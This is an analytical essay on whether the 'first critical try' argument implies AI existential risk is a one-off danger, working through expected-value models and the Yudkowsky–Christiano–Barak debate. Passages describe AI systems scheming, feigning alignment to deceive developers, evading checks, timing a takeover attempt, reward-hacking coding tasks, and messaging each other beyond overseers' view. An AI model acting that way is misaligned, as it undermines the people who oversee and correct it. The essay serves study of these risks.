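# Does the "first critical try" argument make AI risk a one-time danger?

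## Why it matters whether the danger is brief

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Most of the worry about AI concerns alignment, which means ensuring that an AI system's motives do not lead it to try to disempower or kill people. Researchers often use the word more broadly, to mean that a system's goals match well with what people want from it. In that broader sense, a system that put slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea would count as misaligned, as the philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Nobody fears extinction from that system, so only the narrow sense matters here.

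Some of the people most worried about AI make the "first critical try" argument, which holds that alignment has to work the first time an AI system is capable enough to disempower everyone, because a failure would leave nobody able to learn from it and try again. People usually offer this argument as a reason for alarm, but it also suggests that the danger might be over once humanity succeeds. A good deal in the ethics of existential risk depends on whether that is so.

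### High risk and the value of prevention

Many philosophers who study existential risk think that reducing it matters far more than almost anything else. Derek Parfit gave the classic reason in 1984. He compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone, and argued that the second is worse by much more than the extra 1% of deaths, because survivors could rebuild, while extinction would prevent all future lives. Humanity's future might last for billions of years, so even a small cut in the chance of losing it looks enormously valuable. The resulting claim, which Thorstad calls the astronomical value thesis, is that the best available ways of reducing existential risk have astronomically high value.

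Many of the same people think the risk is high now. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation even odds of collapsing by then, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction. Much of the risk they see comes from AI. Ord assigns roughly one chance in ten to a catastrophe from unaligned AI within a hundred years. According to the philosopher Émile Torres, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, puts the chance of annihilation above 95%. Thorstad calls the general view existential risk pessimism and, for concreteness, sets the risk at 20% per century.

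Thorstad argues that, across a range of assumptions, a higher risk makes prevention less valuable or, at best, makes no difference. This is surprising because people normally work harder on likely threats than on unlikely ones. He first made the argument in a 2022 working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, and then in *High risk, low reward*, published in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*.

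### The Simple Model

Thorstad starts from a model he takes from Ord and calls the Simple Model. In this model, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of existential catastrophe, r. Every catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it.

Humanity then has a chance of 1 − r of getting through the present century and collecting its value, a chance of (1 − r)² of getting through the next one as well, and so on. Adding up all the centuries gives the expected value of the future:

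V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to 0.8/0.2, or four centuries' worth of value, and at 0.1% it comes to 999. The pessimist expects a short future because the risk compounds from century to century. At 20% per century, humanity has about an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries and about one chance in 70,000 of lasting fifty. A future of billions of years remains possible, but it adds almost nothing to the sum.

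Now suppose somebody finds a way to cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in any later century. The chance of surviving the century goes up by fr. Survivors gain the present century plus the expected value of everything after it, which is v + v(1 − r)/r, or simply v/r. Multiply the two and r cancels:

fr × v/r = fv

So the value of the intervention does not depend on how high the risk was. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries, and halving a 2% risk adds one percentage point to the chance of a future worth fifty, so the gain is half a century in both cases. The pessimist is right that there is more danger to remove when the risk is 20%, but anyone who survives this century then faces the same 20% risk in the next.

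Since f cannot exceed 1, the value is also capped: even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century of human existence. That is a large value but not an astronomical one, and realistic efforts would achieve a small part of it. An action that cuts the risk by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

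Measuring cuts in risk by percentage points makes things worse for the pessimist, though someone might call it fairer because halving a 20% risk is harder than halving a 2% risk. A cut of a tenth of a percentage point is worth half a century if the risk starts at 0.2%, but half a year if it starts at 20%.

In a blog post about his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad suggests that, without further argument, people on both sides of this debate may have been helping their opponents' case. High estimates of the risk weaken the case for making prevention the top priority, and low estimates strengthen it.

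### Can a better future rescue the pessimist?

Most readers will want to drop the assumption that every century has the same value, because future centuries may hold more people, who live longer and better lives. Thorstad models a century's value as growing in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, then to the square and the cube of that number. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in multiples of the present century's value.

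| Growth in the value of a century | Risk 20% | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | about 75 million |

Growth raises the value of the intervention for both the pessimist and the optimist, but far more for the optimist. Cubic growth would fit a civilisation that expanded through space in every direction at a steady speed. Thorstad thinks it is too generous to assume that such growth would continue indefinitely. Even with cubic growth, the intervention is worth about 60 centuries on the pessimist's estimate of the risk, against 75 million for someone who puts the risk at 0.2%.

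But if value grows exponentially, by at least 25% each century, the growth offsets a 20% risk per century and the expected value of the future is infinite. Thorstad answers that nobody should expect such growth to continue forever. If income per head grew 2.1% a year for 110 centuries, the average income would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars.

That seems right about growth without end, but less so about a single large jump. Suppose that every century from the next one onwards is worth a billion times the present one, because civilisation by then uses a large share of the Sun's energy. Cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth would then be worth about 80 million present centuries, even if the risk stayed at 20% in every later century. A reader raised a similar objection when Thorstad posted the argument online, and he replied that he had not explicitly considered growth that rises quickly and then levels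 off. The result is therefore incomplete for anyone who expects the value of a century to rise enormously very soon. Even so, humanity in this scenario lasts only about four centuries on average, far short of the billion years that most defenders of the astronomical value thesis have in mind.

Making the intervention more powerful helps less than one might hope. If the risk started at 20% per century, an action that cut it by a tenth in every century, forever, would be worth five-ninths of a century. A 90% cut in every century would be worth 45 centuries, but it is hard to think of anything people could do today that would still be reducing risk millions of years from now.

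### The time of perils

The pessimist's best reply is the time of perils hypothesis, on which existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who in 1994 imagined civilisations on many worlds discovering the means to destroy themselves. Some passed safely through "the time of perils" and others perished. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, recounts that Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 called the present "the hinge of history".

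MacAskill, a leading defender of the view that the long-term future should be a moral priority, accepts that the drop in risk is essential to the argument. If extinction risk is high and stays high indefinitely, he writes, humanity cannot expect a very long future, and we lose the grounds for thinking that preventing extinction is enormously valuable.

The drop in risk has to come after only a short perilous period, and Thorstad uses an example to show why. If a person has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend, but will probably have a long and happy life if they survive, it makes sense to spend heavily on getting them through the weekend. If the same daily risk lasts a year, they will almost certainly die before the year ends, whatever anyone does to protect them on the first day. The money is then better spent on making their remaining time pleasant.

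The risk afterwards also has to be very low, lower than common sense might suggest. If it fell from 20% to 1% per century, the formula above would still give an expected future of only 99 centuries, which is less time than has passed since people began farming. To expect a million centuries, humanity would need to reduce the risk to about one in a million per century and keep it there.

Pessimists' own reasons for alarm seem to count against expecting such a drop in risk. They think risk is high because people have invented technologies more destructive than any before, and later technologies will presumably be even more powerful. Thorstad examines three arguments that humanity will nonetheless soon become safe, and finds all of them too weak.

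Sagan and Ord both hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad's main complaint is that they give few details, so he tries to supply some. He considers, for example, what would happen if all nations merged into a single actor that cared about everyone. That actor would represent twenty times as many people as a country with 5% of the world's population, and would attach twenty times as much importance to survival. For China and India, which each hold more than 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Thorstad grants that a twentyfold gain is substantial, but it falls orders of magnitude short of what the pessimist needs.

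Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as societies get richer, they value extra consumption less and have more to lose, so they should shift labour and research into safety until risk heads towards zero. Thorstad ranks this economic argument among the best available. But in Aschenbrenner's model consumption drives the risk, whereas pessimists mostly fear technology, and safety research can itself produce dangerous technology. The result also requires societies to spend their resources optimally, but countries habitually underspend on goods that mostly benefit foreigners and people not yet born.

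The remaining argument is that humanity will spread to other planets. This would help a lot against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk at one in ten thousand over the next century, far below his overall estimate of one in six. Thorstad doubts that colonists on Mars would stop an AI capable of taking over the Earth. The distances between stars might offer real protection, but only many millennia from now. In a forum discussion of Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, which criticises this whole way of thinking, one commenter replied that with ten or more self-sufficient settlements, only a disaster that struck nearly all of them could end civilisation. That is a fair point about many disasters, but the commenter named hostile AI as a possible exception, and pessimists see much of the risk as coming from AI.

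### The argument Thorstad left out

Many pessimists would say that AI itself will end the time of perils. An aligned superintelligent AI might detect and block other threats to humanity, including misaligned AIs. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* entry includes Carl Shulman's reasons for expecting safety within a few centuries. Aligned AI is one of them, and he imagines AI police systems enforcing bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

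In a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad mentions this argument, with the example of an AI that puts civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. He does not try to refute it, because settling it would depend on conceptual and empirical questions too large for one paper. When forum readers asked him about it, he said he was targeting the versions of the hypothesis that do not rely on AI, and that if those versions fail, it becomes more important to be right about AI.

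He is not neutral on this question. Becker quotes him as calling the idea that superintelligent systems could foresee and prevent nearly every future risk "gag-inducingly counterintuitive". In an October 2025 interview for the podcast Into AI Safety, he was still arguing against the singularity hypothesis, which holds that the intelligence of AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds the human level. In his 2026 paper, he disputes a leading argument that AI systems will seek power at humanity's expense. But people who share those doubts are not very pessimistic about AI, so they have nothing to reconcile. The gap in the argument is a problem for people who think AI is very dangerous, because much of their r comes from AI, and their r will fall only if that danger passes.

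The first-critical-try argument might give a reason to think the danger is brief. If alignment has to succeed only once, then much of the pessimist's 20% comes from a single event that humanity will either not survive or soon get past. People make the argument to show that a first failure would be final, but does it also show that a first success would be final?

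## What the first-critical-try argument claims

The best-known version of the argument is the third point in *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect disaster. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

A critical try means running an AI system in conditions where misalignment would lead to an irreversible catastrophe. The first critical try is the first time someone does this, whether or not anyone recognises it. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a system that could design deadly microscopic machines and has permission to build them. Another lacks permission but could get onto the internet and pay someone to mix the ingredients. A third could break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. In each case, people survive only if the system does not try to kill them, because they could not stop it.

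Set out as premises, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. At some point, people will run an AI system that is able to kill everyone, and that will do so if it is misaligned.
2. If the first such system is misaligned, nobody will be left to learn from the failure.
3. People normally solve hard technical problems by failing and trying again.
4. So people will probably fail to align the first such system, and everyone will die.

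Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from the lack of retries. He expects people would work out within a century which ideas were any good if they could go back four years every time an AI destroyed the world. He also thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He would settle for a system that could do something world-changing with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

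Yudkowsky also thinks there is a deadline, because he expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He thinks either the deadline or the lack of retries would be a grave threat to humanity on its own.

### One try at what?

The phrase "one try" is easy to misread. It might mean that everyone dies if the first AI system with general abilities is misaligned. This is false, since existing systems already have fairly general abilities and people have survived a good deal of bad behaviour from them. Or it might mean that people cannot undo the spread of AI through the economy, just as they could not now get rid of electricity or the internet. That is probably true, but it is true of most useful technologies and is no reason to think that AI in particular will kill anyone.

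Yudkowsky instead starts counting at the first general system that could kill everyone. Developers might build hundreds of less dangerous ones before it. "Last try" would be a better name if that system were misaligned and ended humanity. If it were aligned, people would still be around to build another.

### Irreversible does not mean likely

The first two premises establish only that a failure would be final. That is true of every existential risk by definition, and many of them are not worth worrying about. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of someone taking a sip from a bottle of water they have bought. In a sense this is a critical try, because if the water contained a deadly poison, the drinker could not learn from the mistake. But the water is almost certainly safe, so nobody worries. Or suppose that scientists run a small new experiment near a supervolcano. If the experiment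 set off an eruption that killed everyone, humanity would have no second chance, but the scientists can still reasonably go ahead if they have strong evidence that it won't.

Carlsmith also considers a version of the volcano example in which the evidence is less clear and the scientists put the chance of disaster at 10%. Going ahead would be reckless, but whether disaster followed might depend entirely on the volcano, however skilled the scientists were. Something similar might be true of AI. Developers might not know whether a new system is scheming, which means behaving well only to gain power later. If their training methods happen not to produce schemers, they will survive without having learned how to prevent scheming. People could therefore pass a critical try through luck, and learn less from it than they thought.

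The argument therefore relies on the third premise to show that failure is likely. The premise is generally true, but people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as in Carlsmith's example of the moon landing. In such cases, engineers practise in safer conditions that resemble the real ones closely enough, until they have good reason to be confident.

So the argument also depends on the premise that practising on AI systems too weak to kill everyone will not prepare people well enough for the first one that can. Most of the disagreement is about this premise.

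### Why safe tests might not be enough

Yudkowsky defends the missing premise in points 10 to 13 of his list. Developers train an AI system by letting it act, scoring the results and adjusting the system accordingly. He argues that they cannot do this with actions that would kill them, so they have to train the system where misalignment is harmless and hope that its good behaviour carries over to conditions where misalignment is fatal. When a system meets situations in use that differ from those in its training, machine-learning researchers call the change a distribution shift.

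In point 11, Yudkowsky says he believes the first aligned system will have to perform a "pivotal act", a single large action that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His placeholder example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on. The system could not practise this a thousand times, if only because people would notice. Its skills and its alignment would both have to work in a situation far beyond anything it did in training.

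Greater intelligence also changes the situation, even if the task stays the same. A smarter system has options that a weaker one lacked, so a problem that developers patched in the weaker system may come back (point 12), and other problems may appear for the first time (point 13). Yudkowsky's main example of a late problem is a system that deliberately looks aligned in order to deceive its developers. If this problem comes halfway through the sequence that emerges as systems get smarter, about half of all alignment problems will emerge only after systems have begun to deceive people. Developers could try to produce the later problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to predict every dangerous one, reproduce it in the right form, and find a solution that still worked on a much smarter system.

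In the sixth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". He thinks it might not be so hard by itself, because he is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, even though the friend has never had one. But people know much less about how AI systems think, and may be unable to judge whether a system is being honest about work they do not understand. Safe tests also become scarcer as systems become more capable. If a system were extremely good at manipulating people, even talking to it might be dangerous. But Carlsmith adds that a system only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every one that anyone could imagine.

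Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputes most of this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He sees no drastic jump from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. He expects AI systems to carry out very large projects by combining skills learned on smaller tasks with quick feedback, so nobody would need to rehearse the whole project. He also thinks researchers can study deception before it becomes dangerous. If they fail to solve it, they will die regardless of any other problems, but once it is solved they can study those problems with systems that are not deceiving them. So in his view, the point about half of the problems emerging late makes little difference to the overall chance of success.

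That last reply assumes that researchers will have time to study the later problems before any system can kill everyone. Christiano himself expects little time between weak AI systems and very strong ones. If systems become able to kill everyone soon after they become deceptive, researchers who solve deception will have little time to find out what else is wrong.

### Learning something and learning enough

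Christiano's main complaint is that Yudkowsky often conflates the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they cannot learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano accepts the first claim and rejects the second. For instance, researchers can already find out what works by using toy models of alignment failures and standards they cannot yet meet for understanding the inside of an AI system.

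Christiano worries that nothing forces anyone to use this knowledge. In most fields, people fix a problem because their product will not work until they do. But a company can probably build a valuable AI system without solving alignment, so it can carry on until it is too late. He concludes that the lack of retries makes the problem vastly harder for institutions to handle, but does not make the science so much harder.

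Yudkowsky may never have made the second claim. He explicitly grants in his third point that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), published in 2026, he angrily rejects the suggestion that he wants people to ignore earlier AIs and work from theory alone. His example is the Mars Observer, an $813 million spacecraft that NASA lost contact with in 1993, eleven months after launch and three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked into the feed lines during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, tests on the ground and an excellent grasp of the physics. Yudkowsky agrees that all of this helped, but it was not enough to save the spacecraft.

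Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, commented that the two sides disagree about how much carries over from weaker systems to stronger ones, and that *Irretrievability* contains no argument that could settle the amount. That seems right. Historical examples show that one-shot projects can fail despite careful preparation, but a handful of failures cannot show how often this happens. Another of Yudkowsky's examples is Viking 1, which had been working on the surface of Mars for six years when NASA lost it in 1982 because a software update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed its antenna. Yudkowsky also describes how France fortified its borders using lessons from the First World War, but still fell in 1940. One commenter on *Irretrievability* pointed out that Germany also had only one shot, and its plan worked.

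Yudkowsky has a better argument than the analogies. He says the change from today's AI systems to a superintelligence will be far larger than the change from a test chamber to space, and that people understand the inside of an AI system much less well than NASA understood space. He adds that serious engineers succeed at one-shot projects largely because they turn down the ones they do not understand. This is a real reason to expect failure, but it has nothing to do with irreversibility. Someone who expected researchers to understand AI systems well by the first critical try could agree that there are no retries and still be fairly relaxed.

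### Before and After

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restate the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide the history of AI into two periods, Before and After. In the Before period, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist people who want to change its goals. In the After period, an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed, so it must never try. People have to align the AI Before, in a way that still holds After.

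This version depends less on how intelligent an AI is than on what it could get away with. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who wants to make a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of their country and tests him as the mock dictator of a town. The test cannot show what Bob would do with an army, because the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job.

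Researchers might try to get around this by tricking an AI into believing it could take over, then watching what it did. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this would test an AI dumb enough to fall for the trick. A smarter one, they argue, would know the difference between being told it has a weapon and building one it understands in detail. They also don't think it would help to have several superintelligences police one another, because people would get only one try at making that arrangement work too.

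Yudkowsky and Soares also compare alignment research to physics before Einstein. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for centuries, but anyone who used it to send a package to another star at close to the speed of light would have missed. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. They conclude that a theory of alignment might pass every test Before and still fail After.

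Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). He thinks the book is too "binary". AI systems have improved very fast but continuously, and he expects this to go on, with companies giving each generation somewhat more power than the one before. His version of the story has many Bobs. The early ones do the work of an intern, later ones manage teams, and later still one becomes mayor of a real town. He argues that the first sign of trouble would come from a Bob running the whole world only if all the earlier Bobs had hidden their intentions perfectly, even though they did everything else imperfectly.

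Barak expects increasingly large failures that people can learn from long before any failure could end the world. But he thinks things could still go badly, because people might see every one of these failures and not fix the cause. Clara Collier, who also criticised the book, makes a related objection in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*. She thinks the story makes sense only if there is a radical break between the first artificial general intelligence and the systems before it.

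The first commenter in the discussion of Barak's post said that smooth progress does not help, because people in After must still rely on what they learned in Before, however gradual the transition. Another commenter tried to show how gradual progress could produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will act only when the estimate reaches 23%. People would see nothing unusual until it made a full attempt on day 23.

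But an AI that acts when it has a 23% chance of success will fail about three times in four, and people will then have an example to study. People would get no warning only if every misaligned AI waited until it was nearly certain to win. Barak thinks this is unlikely when several companies are running many copies of different systems, some of which would probably reveal that they were misaligned. He also sees no reason why a misaligned AI would care only about taking over the world and never do anything smaller that people would notice.

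Even so, the failures have to be visible, and people have to respond to them properly. One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about scheming disagreed with him about this, and expects companies to train their systems against any misbehaviour they observe until they no longer see any. This would look like progress, but the underlying problem might remain.

Barak accepts that AI systems could cause extinction if they spread through the world's infrastructure and all turned malicious at once, so he allows that there could be a critical try. But he expects people to know more when they reach it than Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

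### What developers have learned so far

Developers already learn from failures at lower stakes, and some want to rely on this for longer. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes a plan for early systems about as capable as human experts. Developers would train a system and then check it in many independent ways, for example by examining its internal workings, trying to provoke bad behaviour and monitoring it after release. If they found signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, rewind part of the training and try again. Anthropic did something similar on a small scale with Claude 3.7, when it caught the model cheating on coding tasks during training and partly fixed the problem.

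The plan assumes that people can fail at alignment repeatedly and survive, as long as they catch each failure before it does irreversible harm. Anthropic expects that half a dozen good checks would be enough for a human-level system, even though no single check is reliable. If that is right, running such a system with these checks is not a critical try.

When developers retrain a system because it failed a check, they favour systems that pass, and a system can pass either because it is aligned or because it is good at evading the check. How much this matters depends on how common misalignment was to begin with. Suppose the checks pass every aligned system and miss one misaligned system in ten. If half of all training runs produce a misaligned system, about one in eleven of the systems that pass will be misaligned. If 99 runs in 100 produce one, about ten in eleven of the systems that pass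 the same checks will be misaligned. Anthropic thinks that with excellent and varied checks, developers might retrain and recheck thousands of times without much trouble, whereas with only two or three checks, a handful of repeats could be too many.

The company also says that its assumptions will probably start to fail once systems are substantially better than humans at reasoning. Such systems might get around the checks in ways no human tester would think of. It hopes that developers will have trustworthy human-level systems to help with the research by then. So even this proposal for learning by trial and error does not cover the kind of system Yudkowsky is talking about.

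Some researchers have nonetheless become much less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) cites David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research. He had found current models more aligned than he expected, and he is optimistic about using weaker, trusted AI systems to supervise stronger ones.

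Adrià Garriga-Alonso went further and left his job in AI safety because he thinks current methods will be enough. He thinks alignment has turned out easier than people expected because they can fail many times and learn from it. He argues that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive strategic advantage (the ability to disempower all humans if it tried), because models are expensive to build, improve slowly during training and have so far progressed very smoothly.

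Liam Robins, by contrast, raised his estimate of the risk from 3.38% to 17.42% in about a year. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), he says this was partly because AI systems had become more intelligent without becoming reliably well behaved. Some had hacked into other organisations' databases or sent each other messages that human overseers could not see, though Robins regards this as fairly weak evidence. Barak's position is in between. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he writes that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

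All these people are reasoning from systems that could not have killed everyone. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks developers can improve their safeguards step by step. But he told Transformer that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", because their models were not yet really superhuman. Greenblatt thinks supervising strong systems with weaker ones has gone better than he expected, but that a lot will start to break once systems are far beyond human ability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects problems to be especially likely when AI systems go from less powerful than humans to more powerful, since they will then have many more ways to act, including ways to hide what they are doing.

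Experience has given people some reason to doubt Yudkowsky's conclusion that failure is probable, but it cannot show directly that alignment will survive the change he is worried about. A fall from 40–50% to 5–8% is a large change in the estimated likelihood of failure, but it is not a change of view about whether a failure would be final. The likelihood may also depend heavily on effort. Greenblatt has written that the risk from misalignment could fall to 7% if governments coordinated and developers invested heavily in safety.

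### After a success

The premises don't cover what happens if people align the first system that could have killed them. Premise 1 could also be true of the second such system, or the hundredth, and a misaligned hundredth system would be as deadly as a misaligned first. Carlsmith remarks that each later leap into new dangerous conditions is a "try" of its own, with no more room for mistakes. Yudkowsky wants the first aligned system to perform a pivotal act so that nobody can make a second, misaligned one, but that is a separate step, and the lack of retries on the first system doesn't guarantee it.

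## One-off and ongoing risk in numbers

If aligning the first dangerous system ended the danger, the risk would be temporary, unlike the risk in the Simple Model, which is the same every century. Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014).

An ongoing risk builds up for as long as a situation lasts. Asteroids are the usual example. The chance that a large one will hit the Earth in any given year is tiny, but the total risk grows every year. Bostrom compares this to a soldier poking his head above a parapet, who is more likely to be hit by a sniper the longer he keeps it there.

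A one-off risk comes from making a change, and it ends once the change is complete. Crossing a minefield is a one-off risk, and running across twice as fast does not halve the danger. Bostrom calls ongoing risks "state risks" and one-off risks "step risks", though Ord prefers "transition risks" for the latter.

Even a very small ongoing risk adds up eventually. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural disasters have less than a one in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in a given year. At exactly that rate, the risk would be about one in 8,700 over a century and 68% over a million years.

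The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* describes AI as perhaps the clearest example of a one-off risk. Bostrom was more cautious, writing only that creating superintelligence might be one if it happened fast. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) supports the label by arguing that once superintelligence exists, either it has caused a catastrophe or it could prevent all further ones. This assumes that a successful AI could make the world safe and that someone would use it for that. A risk is one-off only if it vanishes afterwards, so calling AI a one-off risk assumes that a first success would be final.

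### Raising the sail

Thorstad thinks people often go wrong by using humanity's total risk over all time instead of its risk per century. In one of his examples, described in the EA Forum post *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, somebody claims to have cut the risk of extinction over the next billion years by one in a hundred million. This seemingly modest claim can be true only if humanity now has at least that much chance of lasting a billion years, which would require a constant risk of less than two in a million per century. Pessimists put this century's risk about a hundred thousand times higher.

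In the discussion of that post, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that risk per century can be a misleading unit. He gave the example of people on a boat, who face an ongoing risk of falling off the side and also risk falling in while putting up the sail, which they need to do only once.

Suppose that putting up the sail carries a 50% risk of falling in and that nothing else on the boat is dangerous. Nobody knows when the people on board will try it, but they have already spent one century without trying. Cotton-Barratt estimates the chance of an attempt in the next century with Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating how likely something is from a short record. Under this rule, if something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no attempts in one century, the chance of an attempt in the next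 is 1/3. If another N centuries go by without an attempt, it falls to 1/(3 + N).

To fall in during some particular later century, the people must first leave the sail alone for N centuries, then try, then fail. The chance that they leave it alone for that long is 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 and so on for N terms, which comes to 2/(N + 2). The risk in the century after that, as seen from today, is therefore:

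2/(N + 2) × 1/(N + 3) × 1/2 = 1/((N + 2)(N + 3))

This gives about 17% for the next century and about 0.01% for the century that begins 100 centuries from now. The total over any number of centuries never exceeds 50%, because there is only one attempt and it has a 50% chance of going well. The table compares the sail with an ongoing risk that also starts at one in six but stays constant.

| Century from now | Risk from the sail in that century | Still aboard at its end | Still aboard if the risk were always 1/6 |
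|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 16.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 2nd | 8.3% | 75.0% | 69.4% |
| 10th | 0.76% | 58.3% | 16.2% |
| 50th | 0.04% | 51.9% | 0.01% |
| 101st | 0.01% | 51.0% | about 1 in 99 million |

Someone who knew only that the next century carried a 17% risk could not tell which of these two situations they were in. Under the Simple Model, a risk of 1/6 would give them an expected five more centuries, whereas in the sail example they would have a 50% chance of an indefinitely long future.

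Waiting would not necessarily make this clearer. If the sail is still down after fifty centuries, the people on board face a risk of nearly 1% in the next century. They still face the same single 50% risk as at the start, spread over many centuries because nobody knows when the sail will go up. Measured by risk per century, though, their time of perils has lasted thousands of years and is not over.

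Humanity's long-run chance of survival depends on whether the danger stops after a success. If an ongoing risk fell from 1/6 in the first century to 1/8 in the second, 1/10 in the third, and so on, humanity would have only about a 15% chance of lasting 100 centuries, and would be certain to die out eventually. People on the boat face the same risk in each century if they have not yet tried to raise the sail, but they face no further risk once they have raised it successfully. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if its risk, added up over all future time, comes to a finite total. An ongoing risk therefore has to fall towards zero, and fall fast enough to keep that total finite.

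### Why should the danger stop?

The commenter titotal found the sail metaphor more misleading than helpful. Societies have always been changing from one state to another, so calling something a transition does not show that risk will fall afterwards. The invention of nuclear weapons was a huge change, but the danger has continued ever since, rising and falling with relations between the countries that own them. titotal saw no reason to expect later inventions to be different, because technology seems to have raised ongoing risk since early humanity.

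Cotton-Barratt conceded that the sail metaphor was not an argument that risk would fall a long way, and said it was completely legitimate to ask why this transition should differ from earlier ones. He agreed that nuclear risk is mostly ongoing, but still thought most AI risk was one-off. He agreed, too, that a gradual decline in ongoing risk would support his case equally well. He thought the metaphor made the problem easier to think about when most of the danger comes from a single change and nobody knows when it will happen.

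Another commenter suggested that even nuclear risk might look one-off over a long enough period, because the area the world's weapons could destroy has shrunk. But countries can build more weapons, so a few decades of decline is weak evidence that the danger will never return.

The two kinds of risk can overlap. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that a freak wave might wash someone overboard while they were putting up the sail. The longer they took, the greater this danger would be, even though they would face it only once. The arrival of very capable AI could be similar. Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), allows that superintelligence may arrive through a gradual series of advances and new uses, with no particular moment of launch. If companies spent many years running systems they could not fully trust, the risk of the transition would depend partly on how long it took.

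titotal is right that the label proves nothing. The sail example shows that a high risk this century is compatible with a very long future, which the Simple Model rules out for all practical purposes. It does not show that AI is like the sail. If people had to raise a new sail every century, each with its own 50% risk, almost nobody would stay aboard for long.

### The value of surviving a short dangerous period

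Thorstad includes a time of perils in one of the models in *High risk, low reward*. Humanity faces a risk of r per century for N centuries, starting with the present one. If it survives them all, the risk drops permanently to a much lower level, r_l. The expected value of the future from then on is:

V_SAFE = v(1 − r_l)/r_l

This is the Simple Model's formula with the lower risk put in. Now suppose that somebody cuts the present century's risk by a fraction f, and changes nothing else. The value of doing so is:

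fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ f V_SAFE

The first term is the extra value humanity can expect while the danger lasts. It can never exceed v, the value of one century, so any astronomical value has to come from the second term. The intervention prevents a catastrophe this century with probability fr. Humanity must then survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries, which it does with probability (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹. If it survives them, the future after that is worth V_SAFE.

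Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when r is 20%. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01% per century, the cut is worth 160 centuries. (His text gives the later risk for the 160 figure as 0.1%, but his table and formula both give 0.01%.) If the later risk is 1%, the cut is worth only 1.6 centuries. A longer dangerous period also lowers the value. With a later risk of 0.01%, the cut is worth about 27 centuries if the danger lasts ten centuries, and a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty.

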